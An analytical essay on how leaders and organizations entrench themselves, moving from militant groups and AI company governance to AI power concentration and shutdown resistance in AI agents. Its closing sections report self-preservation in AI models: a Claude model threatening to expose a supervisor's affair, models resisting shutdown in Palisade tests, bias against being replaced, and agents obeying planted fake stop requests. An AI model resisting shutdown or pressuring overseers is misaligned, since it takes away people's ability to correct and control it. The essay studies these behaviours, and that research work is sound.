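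Price also found that groups were more likely to end after a leader resigned or was thrown out by the members, and he couldn't distinguish these effects from the effect of a killing or capture. He takes this as evidence that succession itself is dangerous. It may be, but members often oust a leader because the group is failing, and leaders who make peace with the government sometimes lead the group to do the same. Some of his large multiplier probably comes from groups that were already close to ending.

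The evidence suggests that *q* is real but modest for a typical group and varies widely between groups. Jordan's work is most useful on why it varies.

### Bureaucracy and one-person control

Jordan's 2014 article, *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, argues that older and larger groups tend to develop bureaucratic features, which give them a clear process of succession. She uses "bureaucracy" to mean a division of administrative work, with rules and procedures that people follow. Like an ordinary organization, a bureaucratic group can still be highly centralized. One commander may make every important decision while a treasurer keeps the accounts, each region has an appointed head, and everyone knows which deputy takes over if the commander dies.

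The Islamic State of Iraq was a group of this kind. Captured documents showed that it and its predecessor had developed bureaucratic traits, although keeping records endangered their security. In April 2010 it lost its two most senior leaders. Four years later, under a new leader, it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and declared a caliphate. Its bureaucracy and the civil war in Syria both contributed. The war gave it room to grow, but a group that could not replace its leaders could hardly have taken the opportunity.

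In groups at the other extreme, members follow a particular person. Price describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose doctrine combined Buddhism, Christian prophecies of the apocalypse and New Age medicine. Its leader had to explain how these fitted together, and the sect lost more than 90% of its members after his arrest. The Solar Temple, another sect with an elaborate doctrine, ended after its leader killed himself.

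Militant leaders have good reasons to prefer the second kind of group. A written list of members helps a successor, but it also helps the police. A deputy who knows how to run everything can take over after the leader dies, or have him killed. Price recounts that Abu Nidal, who led a Palestinian group, had 170 followers killed in one night because he suspected them of treason. In the earlier formula, bureaucracy lowers *q*, but it may raise *a* by making the group easier to penetrate, and *d* by making the leader easier to replace. A leader who cares mainly about his own position may accept a high *q* for the same reasons that Guinea's Sékou Touré left important posts empty.

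Jordan acknowledges that Peru's Shining Path doesn't fit her theory easily. Its size and age should have protected it, yet it declined after losing its leadership. Price notes that its founder, Abimael Guzmán, had prepared none of his lieutenants to take command. Jordan puts more weight on the fact that the group had lost its popular support, which would have supplied recruits and money after a leader's arrest. Johnston thinks Guzmán's capture in 1992 crippled the group's bid for power, but Jordan dates the significant decline in its activity to the arrest of his successor in 1999. If Jordan is right, the group survived the loss of Guzmán even though he had concentrated power in himself.

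Religious groups may combine a low *a* with a high *q*. In Price's data, religious groups that kept their leaders had a 77% lower risk of ending than nationalist groups that kept theirs. Losing a leader raised the risk by a factor almost five times as large for religious groups as for nationalist ones, so the two kinds of group face roughly equal risk once their leaders are gone (0.23 × 5 is about 1.15). Price concludes that religious groups are easier to destroy because their leaders interpret the doctrine, while Jordan expects them to be harder to destroy because followers already know it. The raw counts slightly support Jordan, since 16 of the 36 religious groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, compared with 23 of the 36 nationalist ones.

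None of this measures centralization directly. Price came closest by recording whether a group had one leader or several, which made no significant difference to its survival. He rightly calls this a weak measure, since two co-leaders can monopolize decisions as thoroughly as one. Losing a founder also did not do detectably more damage than losing a later leader, although it does in companies.

Al-Qaeda shows that losing a leader can affect parts of one organization differently. Files from Osama bin Laden's house revealed that he was still closely involved in planning when American forces killed him in 2011, although analysts had described the group as a loose movement. It took about six weeks to name his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, as successor. Yet according to a review of Jordan's book in War on the Rocks, bin Laden's death had little effect on affiliates such as those in the Sahel, the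 region south of the Sahara, because he had never had much control over them. A centralized core could therefore have suffered badly while most fighters carried on as before.

### Safe havens in Afghanistan

Central control may be riskier for a militant group that lacks a safe haven, a territory where its enemies cannot seriously disrupt it. The political scientist Abdulkader Sinno argues this in *Organizations at War in Afghanistan and Beyond* (2008), a study of the factions that fought in Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion of 1979. He finds that centralized organizations are generally more effective, but that among groups without a safe haven, decentralized ones are more resilient.

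A centralized force depends on messages. Local commanders report to headquarters, which compares the reports, decides where to fight and sends back orders and supplies. In a safe haven, the leadership can concentrate its fighters on one target, move them away from their home districts and discipline commanders who make private deals with the enemy. If the leadership has no haven, the enemy can interrupt the messages or attack the headquarters, and commanders who are used to waiting for orders may do nothing. Losing contact with headquarters does much less harm to commanders who raise their own men and choose their own targets, but their independence also makes it hard to get them all to attack one city.

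The war against the Soviet Union fits this account well. The resistance parties had offices in Pakistan, but local commanders with loose ties to them did most of the fighting. Soviet forces could reach nearly any valley but could not destroy the resistance as a whole. When the Soviet army left in February 1989, the resistance needed to capture cities, and it did badly. Its assault on Jalalabad that spring failed, and President Najibullah's government lasted until 1992, falling after Soviet aid had stopped and a powerful militia had changed sides.

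The Taliban, a much more centralized movement, emerged around Kandahar in 1994 and took Kabul two years later. In 2001 American air power left them no safe place in the country, and their government fell within about two months. Sinno's argument would predict both their rise and their fall. However, Pakistan supported their rise, and few organizations of any structure would have kept their cities against the world's strongest air force.

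Events since the book appeared are a fairer test. The Taliban's leaders rebuilt the movement from Pakistan, where they were much safer. Their founder, Mullah Omar, died in 2013, and his deputies hid his death for two years. An American strike killed his successor in 2016, and the movement named a new leader within days. It recaptured Kabul in 2021. The leadership survived two losses in three years, as both Sinno and Jordan would expect of one with a refuge and an accepted way of choosing successors.

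Ahmad Shah Massoud's organization in the northeast, one of the more centralized anti-Taliban forces, also survived his assassination on September 9, 2001. A deputy took command, the organization held its territory, and its troops entered Kabul two months later. This is weak evidence about *q*, because the American intervention began within weeks and the organization might have broken up without it.

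The theory is hard to test because havens are partly earned. A well-organized group is better at capturing territory and at persuading a neighbouring government to shelter it, so success and a safe haven could go together even if centralization made no difference. It can also be unclear who has a haven. The resistance parties' headquarters in Pakistan were safe throughout the Soviet war, but their fighters in Afghanistan were not. If a researcher decides whether such a group had a haven only after seeing who won, the theory can explain almost any result.

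In the formula, a haven lowers *d* by protecting the leader and, for a centralized group, lowers *a* by protecting its communications. Neither Price nor Johnston measured havens. This may partly explain why outcomes vary so much around their average effects, since the same kind of leadership can help a group in a protected valley and weaken it in a heavily policed city.

### Hezbollah and Hamas after 2024

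Israel's campaigns of 2024 and 2025 removed more senior leaders in a short time than groups lost in most of the earlier cases. In September 2024 Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the Lebanese movement Hezbollah for 32 years, and within days it killed his expected successor. Hezbollah named Nasrallah's longtime deputy, Naim Qassem, as leader about a month after Nasrallah's death. Nasrallah had himself taken over when Israel killed his predecessor in 1992.

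Hamas lost its political chief, Ismail Haniyeh, in July 2024 and his replacement, Yahya Sinwar, in October. It then put a committee of five in charge instead of a single successor. Like Iran's government after the death of Ali Khamenei, it seems to have coped with these losses partly by sharing power among several leaders. A year later it was still able to negotiate a ceasefire with Israel.

Both organizations were more than 35 years old and had large memberships, social services and established deputies, so Jordan's theory predicts that they would survive, and Price's estimates suggest that losing a leader would add little to their risk of ending. Both emerged much weaker, but it is hard to say how much of the damage came from losing leaders, because Israel had also destroyed weapons, killed thousands of fighters and devastated Gaza, which Hamas governed. Nasrallah's death may have mattered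 most for Hezbollah's later decisions. Two months after he died, the group accepted a ceasefire without his condition that the war in Gaza end.

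## The companies and projects that control advanced AI

A company's leader is usually removed by its own board, whereas militant groups usually lose theirs to an enemy. The board needs both the authority to dismiss him and the power to make the dismissal last. At the companies that build the most capable AI, the board may have only the authority. The chief executive, the company and the industry are also worth considering separately, because a chief executive who can't be removed can run a company that is losing to its rivals, and the same few companies can dominate an industry while the lead among them keeps changing.

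### Who can remove the leadership

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta because his shares carry ten votes each, so the directors who could dismiss him need his votes to keep their seats. Elon Musk had a large majority of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, well before SpaceX went public in June 2026. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a narrow majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. They could replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, or keep him even if every other shareholder objected.

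OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the choice of directors to a body that is supposed to care about more than profit.

| Company | Who chooses the directors who can dismiss the chief executive | Main obstacle to using that power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Nine of its 11 members, including the chief executive, also sit on the company's board |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses most of them | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
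| Google | Two founders with a joint majority of votes | The founders would have to agree |
| Meta | The chief executive | He would have to dismiss himself |
| SpaceX (xAI) | The chief executive | He would have to dismiss himself |

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Only OpenAI's board has openly tested its authority over a chief executive. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors controlled the whole company, including the for-profit subsidiary that built and sold its products, and investors could not vote them out. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with them, and nobody else had the legal power to reverse the decision.

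More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Within five days it agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats.

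Most of the staff were ready to leave with Altman, which saved his job. In the earlier formula, their readiness to leave meant that *q*, the risk that a leader's exit ends the organization, was high. A leader can therefore make his own removal less likely, lowering *d*, by raising *q*. Ferdinand Lassalle's threat to resign from his workers' association in 1864 worked the same way.

A better-prepared board might have succeeded in dismissing Altman. The directors gave the staff little explanation and had no successor the staff would accept.

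### What the restructuring changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that the board could therefore in theory fire Altman again, as it did in November 2023, although its membership had almost entirely changed.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the final terms. The nonprofit alone appoints the new company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one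 that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

Shareholders also gained the power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of them in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan. This is a fairly weak threat to directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's stake at 26% when the deal closed, and Microsoft's at about 27%. If votes follow those stakes and the nonprofit objects, its opponents need about 90% of the other shares, which they cannot reach without Microsoft. Even if the vote succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

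The overlap between the two boards is a bigger obstacle to independent control. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreement, reports that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. A majority is six, so a vote against Altman would need at least four directors who sit with him on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the nonprofit's directors as largely deferring to him.

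Business ties may make directors even more reluctant to oppose the chief executive. The *Report Card* lists OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, both hold shares. Board chair Bret Taylor's company is also an OpenAI partner. Directors with such ties have more to lose from a fight with the chief executive than an outsider would, though none of this proves that a director has put his own interests first.

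The safety committee has used its power at least a little. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He reported no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes this as encouraging but found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Without staff, the committee's part-time directors would have to rely mostly on the company for information.

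Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. He, at least, is unlikely to defer out of ignorance. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

OpenAI has kept its chief executive and most of its formal mission while changing many of the rules meant to serve that mission. It removed the caps on investors' profits, and the nonprofit lost its exclusive right to govern AGI. Michels predicted this kind of drift. The rules, including the nonprofit's powers, may change again when OpenAI sells shares to the public. It filed confidentially to do so in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions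 itself for* (2026).

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Before going public, Anthropic tried to settle who would control the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the share sale, describes two special shares that carry votes but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

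All the ordinary voting shares together can never outvote the founders' one share, so members of the public have very little say, however much they invest. In November 2026, they bought 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of $81.3 billion.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders can give away 98% of their own shares without losing this control. Each has pledged to give away 80%. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a founder who keeps the pledge would still have about $4 billion invested in the company. That is a strong financial reason to care about the company's value, though a much weaker one than before.

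The trust's directors have the formal power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the founders, but they might not succeed if they tried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take over only once enough founders have left.

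The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders remain and 90 days have passed with the number still below three. As an invented example, suppose that each founder independently has a 5% chance of leaving in any year. Control by a single founder would then last a median of about 13 or 14 years, while the shared arrangement, which ends only when five founders have left, would last a median of about 20. In this example, sharing control entrenches the group for longer than any one member could expect to stay. The estimate would be too high if a quarrel drove several founders out together. The rules discourage quarrels a little, because the founders' share follows the public's votes if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote.

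The arrangement also handles succession better than one-person control does, because the trust will already have recognized authority to choose most of the directors when the founders leave. No one knows yet whether employees would follow the trust if it dismissed a founder they liked.

### How companies with unequal votes perform

Dual-class shares, which give insiders extra votes, have become common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, in which 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, the figure was 15 of 31.

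Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while single-class ones have trailed by 2.4 points. So there is no sign that protecting founders from shareholders quickly ruins technology companies.

Three years is too short to learn much about entrenchment, though. A founder who keeps control has usually just built something valuable. Problems should come later, when he is older or the industry has changed and nobody can remove him. In the 1985 study, share prices rose after founders' deaths, which fits this.

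Selection is also a problem, because investors are most willing to accept weak voting rights in companies they badly want to own. Dual-class companies may therefore have had better prospects from the start. And a return measures how a company did compared with what buyers expected. If buyers had already discounted the shares because of the founder's control, a good return shows only that they discounted them too much. Returns also don't measure survival, because a company can disappoint its shareholders for decades without closing.

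### Rivals at the frontier

Secure control over a company does not protect its leaders from competitors. In the autumn of 2026, no AI developer kept a clear lead for long. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis on October 28, but by November 18 models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places. On another index, by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 in early November. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equaled about four months of progress, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score about a week later.

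Customers respond to these changes. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered poor by the company's standards and attributed partly to customers' disappointment with some of its models. Anthropic has also told investors in a filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its AI. This suggests that the company doesn't feel entrenched, although such filings tend to list every possible danger.

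Public rankings are hard to reconcile with any company having already locked in its position. They could miss a private lead, though, since companies use some models they have not released.

The industry looks more entrenched than any company in it. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A newcomer would have to buy from these companies, often while competing with them, and would need a great deal of money. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, according to Mowshowitz. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion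 from the public and that Anthropic raised even more five months later.

Some of these companies also own shares in their rivals. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI. If Anthropic's models beat Google's, Google loses customers but gains as an investor. Much of the profit can therefore stay with the same small group even if the leading company changes every few weeks.

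Central control within companies doesn't seem to be the main reason for any of this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places on the Artificial Analysis index in November, and they are the only three of the five companies not controlled by a single person. If the places had been assigned at random among the five, both one-person companies would have missed out one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence against one-person control. The cost of chips and data centres is a simpler explanation for why the industry has so few companies.

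### Whether a lead could reinforce itself

The balance among rivals might not last. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could give a tiny group lasting control over most important decisions.

The argument starts with the fact that large organizations need many people's help, and any of those people can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI does the work, a small group can act without persuading anyone, and people whose labour is no longer needed would gain little by striking. The group could then use its wealth to gain political influence, use that influence to protect its wealth, and use its control of information to stop others from noticing or organizing.

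Stead and Hobbs apply similar reasoning to leaders. Heads of state have depended on generals and officials, and heads of companies on boards and senior executives. AI systems loyal to the leader could replace all of them. If AI systems had replaced most of OpenAI's employees before its crisis, a threatened walkout by the few dozen who remained might not have worried the board, and the board's legal authority would have been more effective. But if those systems had answered to the chief executive personally, he might not have needed the employees' support.

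Whether the leading developer pulls further ahead of its rivals depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that a company is six months ahead of its closest rival and that both use AI to speed up their research. If capability doubles every six months for each, the leader stays twice as capable as its rival. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes six months, the next three, and each one after that half as long as the last. After nine months the leader has doubled its capability twice while its rival is only halfway to its first doubling, so the same six-month lead gives it a much larger advantage in capability.

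80,000 Hours acknowledges that the feedback may be weak, or may fade soon enough for others to catch up. The lead changed hands rapidly in 2026, which is consistent with weak feedback so far, although AI was not yet doing all of the research. Laws might also spread the gains. Most people who are powerful today have good reason to resist a takeover by one group, because they would lose out. Someone trying to seize power may also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them.

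If the feedback were strong enough, the result would probably be more durable than earlier forms of one-person rule, because no foreign rival or popular uprising would be left to threaten it. In the formula, *a* would fall along with *d*. But this is a forecast about conditions that have never existed, and the historical cases can't confirm it because the rulers in all of them needed other people.

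### One project or several

Some people want a single project, perhaps run by one or more governments, to control the most advanced AI. Critics have compared such a project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner the power to dominate everyone else and corrupts even those who mean well. They intended the comparison to present only the case against the project.

Part of that case is about legitimacy. Everyone outside the project would depend on its goodwill, and even those it treated kindly would have lost something important. The rest is about how power affects the people who hold it. Most people behave decently partly because they need the cooperation of others with similar power. A project that needed nobody would be free of that pressure, and it would attract people who wanted to control it. Two or three projects could check one another, unless they colluded.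 Letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models would spread the benefits, but someone would still decide who got access.

The case for a single project is mainly about safety, and it is a serious one. Developers in a race may each skip precautions for fear that another will finish first, and a sole developer would not have that reason to hurry. The frontier in 2026, with leads measured in days, is close to such a race. Wide access to powerful AI could also help people make biological weapons, and a single project could restrict that access.

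80,000 Hours replies that competing to become the sole developer could itself make rivals more reckless, and that regulation and international agreements might reduce the same dangers. It does not claim to know whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks on balance. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher, accepts that the dangers are real but argues that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. It also doubts that anyone can reach a decentralized future by centralized means.

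A single project could plausibly be more careful in its first years because it would not be racing a rival, but its later conduct would depend on whether outsiders could still correct it. As with primogeniture, a succession rule is useful only if the people in charge cannot change it. A single project would need to adopt such a rule before it became powerful, because its members would have the least reason to accept one afterwards.

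### Checks from outside

Governments can still impose some limits. Under its agreement with California, OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. The state's lawyers meet senior staff at least quarterly, and neither side can end the agreement alone. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety from both OpenAI and Anthropic. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that an attack by its AI agents on another company was foreseeable because of poor safeguards.

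In early December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that hires its own auditor can usually replace it. An audit can still matter if its findings reach someone with the power to act on them. At OpenAI that could be the nonprofit's safety committee, which can stop a release but seems to lack the staff to investigate one. At Meta, a report critical of the chief executive's decisions would go to directors he can replace.

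None of these measures is designed to remove a chief executive, and some could help entrench established companies. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for audits and lawyers that a new competitor would struggle to afford. 80,000 Hours also warns that stricter government control might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The danger from officials is smaller while two states, Congress and several federal agencies can each investigate independently, although a company can exploit the delays and gaps between them.

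## AI agents: unified goals, committees and teams

The systems that these companies build increasingly work as agents that choose their own steps to complete a task and may run for days. Their operators must be able to stop or change them, and some researchers have long expected capable agents to resist. A single agent has no leader separate from the organization, so the relevant distinction is between the agent's own survival and the survival of its goals.

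### Why almost any goal could favour survival

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that pursuing a goal gives an AI agent reason to keep itself running and its goal unchanged, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. If an agent's only goal is to catalogue a library's maps, switching it off would leave the remaining maps uncatalogued, so it has reason to stay on even if it has no fear of death. Changing its goal to cataloguing coins would also leave the maps uncatalogued, so its current goal gives it reason to prevent that too. The same reasoning applies if the original goal is cataloguing coins, making profits or researching cancer. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful.

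Strictly, the argument supports preserving the goal more than preserving the agent. An agent whose goal is to catalogue maps should step aside if a faster cataloguer becomes available.

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical version of this argument in 2021. In a very simplified form, suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves a choice of three others. If we rank the four outcomes at random, the best one requires staying on three times out of four, so most goals favour staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what holds for most possible goals. This seems right, since developers don't pick an agent's goals at random, although they don't choose them very precisely either.

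*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a related point about Bostrom's version. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Resisting shutdown would then help with the maps but conflict with that respect, and we can't say whether the agent would resist without knowing how much weight it gives each goal. Bostrom's argument still applies to an agent without that respect, which a developer could build by accident.

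### A committee in which everyone has a veto

So far the agent has had one complete ranking of outcomes, much like an organization with one person in charge. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that such an agent, if it can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button, will reliably try to prevent the press when it prefers to keep running and will try to cause it when it prefers to be off. The proof makes some standard assumptions about rational choice and assumes that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button as such. The agent does neither only if it ranks the two outcomes exactly equal, and the slightest change in either outcome breaks the tie.

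John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that has no complete ranking of outcomes and behaves like a committee that changes nothing unless every member agrees. In the invented example below, two members score what happens if the operator shuts the agent down tonight and if it runs for another week.

| | Shut down tonight | Runs another week |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1, who values a tidy finish | 8 | 5 |
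| Member 2, who values output | 3 | 10 |
| Single agent that adds up both scores | 11 | 15 |

The single agent would give up as many as 4 points to prevent a shutdown. The committee could prevent a planned shutdown, or cause one when none is planned, if each member gave up one point, but it does neither. Member 1 vetoes preventing a shutdown because it would fall from 8 points to 4, and Member 2 vetoes causing one because it would fall from 10 points to 2.

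Unlike a tie, this lack of preference can survive a small improvement to one option. If Member 2's 10 became an 11, both vetoes would still stand. Thornley calls this a preferential gap and proposes training agents to have one between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent would still prefer good work to bad work in runs of the same length, so it could be useful without trying to lengthen its run.

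However, a veto also protects the status quo, so whether the committee entrenches itself depends on whether the operator needs its consent to shut the agent down. The committee in the example accepts the shutdown only because it will happen unless the members act. If the operator needed their consent, the agent would keep running by default, and Member 2's veto would block the shutdown.

Vetoes can also preserve the distribution of power inside the group, so shared control of this kind could be very good at perpetuating itself. Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, where every trader can refuse a trade. The traders will never spontaneously agree to redistribute their wealth, so the rich stay rich unless everyone accepts a trade that changes that.

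### Whether the gaps would last

A traditional objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences will let others lead it, step by step, into a loss. Suppose the agent has no preference between a rare stamp and a watch, nor between the watch and the same stamp with a torn corner. It might swap the stamp for the watch and then the watch for the torn stamp. Many writers on AI have concluded that advanced agents will have complete preferences, because otherwise they could be exploited.

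Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows this. The agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the intact stamp, it refuses the torn one. The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, so the gaps don't have to be a weakness.

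Wentworth raised a different problem in a follow-up, *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that the members of such a committee will tend to make deals that fill in the missing preferences. In the example, Member 1 loses three points and Member 2 gains seven if the shutdown is prevented, before any payment. Suppose their scores are swapped on a second job. If each member agrees in advance to give way on the job where it loses three, each gains four points overall, and the committee now blocks both shutdowns. Thornley answered that this assumes a crude committee whose members judge each trade on its own. He may be right that a better rule needs no such deals, but an agent that can make them would be a worry for anyone relying on its vetoes.

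Training may be the bigger difficulty. Thornley and his collaborators have trained small agents in gridworlds (simple simulated mazes) by reducing the reward each time an agent repeats a run length it has recently chosen. The agents learn to vary the length while still collecting rewards efficiently. They are far simpler than a language model that writes software for two days. Commercial training mostly rewards finished tasks, and an agent usually has to keep running to finish, so further training could restore the preference that the designers had removed. Thorstad also argues that remedies for shutdown resistance impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. Companies whose lead lasts a few weeks may be unwilling to accept that loss.

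A unified agent could also prefer to stop when asked. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it on request. If training could reliably produce that preference, the agent would not need a committee, but it is hard to make the preference strong and general enough.

### Many services in place of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested avoiding unified agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI could provide everything people want from a general agent through many separate services, each with a limited task, budget and time. A translation service, for example, doesn't need long-term plans. Even the work of developing new AI could be divided among services, with people deciding which products to use. A service has little to gain from outlasting its task,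 so the argument from instrumental convergence applies much less strongly to it.

The main objection is that customers often want one system to do the whole job, and by 2026 the leading companies were selling such systems. Linked services might also produce behaviour that nobody assigned to any of them.

A world of services might also be hard to shut down. If users can replace any one service with another, losing one does almost no damage to the rest, just as a new president every six years did no damage to Mexico's ruling party. People might come to depend on the whole collection as they depend on the banking system. Drexler's proposal makes individual services less likely to defend themselves, but the collection could last a very long time because ending it would be too disruptive.

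### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

In a contrived fictional scenario that Anthropic reported in 2025, one of its Claude 4 models learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a more systematic test. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

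Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. Its researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. When warned that a shutdown might come and that it must allow it, Gemini complied in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the instructions also made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, it complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace it. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model.

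A critic commenting on the post replied that DeepMind's experiment doesn't refute instrumental convergence. The models may have reasoned that staying on would help them finish the maths, but given more weight to a clear order. This is a good reply because Omohundro's argument doesn't require a desire to survive for its own sake. The experiment is strong evidence against such a desire in this setting, but weaker evidence about what agents will do when no instruction covers the case.

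Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency rather than disobedience. They asked 23 models to decide, in 1,000 invented cases, whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model answered twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted it as self-preservation when a model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second. Thirteen models did this more than 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

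Models that reasoned for longer before answering were usually more consistent. The bias was also weaker when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the same system, which fits the idea that an agent can accept being replaced if enough of it carries on. But the test probably measures partisanship better than it measures a tendency to survive. A high score may only mean that a model argues for whichever side it is assigned. It favours "itself" in both roles, even the second, where it has not yet been installed and has nothing to preserve.

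The most informative results come from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which inserted stop requests into records of ordinary software work and asked seven current models to respond. The models could check a signature to confirm whether the request came from their real operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the kind of task. *ShutdownMod* also includes smaller tests without the signature check, and others in which a fake stop request was planted in a file the agent was reading. The table shows the results for one set of tasks, which the agents carried out through the command line.

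| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

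Much of what looks like resistance is therefore doubt about who is asking. An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, and when models had no way to check requests, those that obeyed real ones most often also tended to obey fake ones. But in tests based on recorded conversations with developers, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models' usual explanations were that the task came first, that it was nearly finished, or that the request looked suspicious. These may not be the real causes, but they sound more like the map cataloguer's reasoning than a fear of death.

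Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Its 2026 constitution generally puts this ahead of the models' other aims when they conflict, because current models may have flawed values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in the role-swap test, and Fable 5, also an Anthropic model, almost always stopped when it could check a request. These results are what one would expect if the training works, but neither study isolated its effect. Fable 5's 23% when it couldn't check also shows that its behavior depends heavily on whether it can recognize oversight as appropriate.

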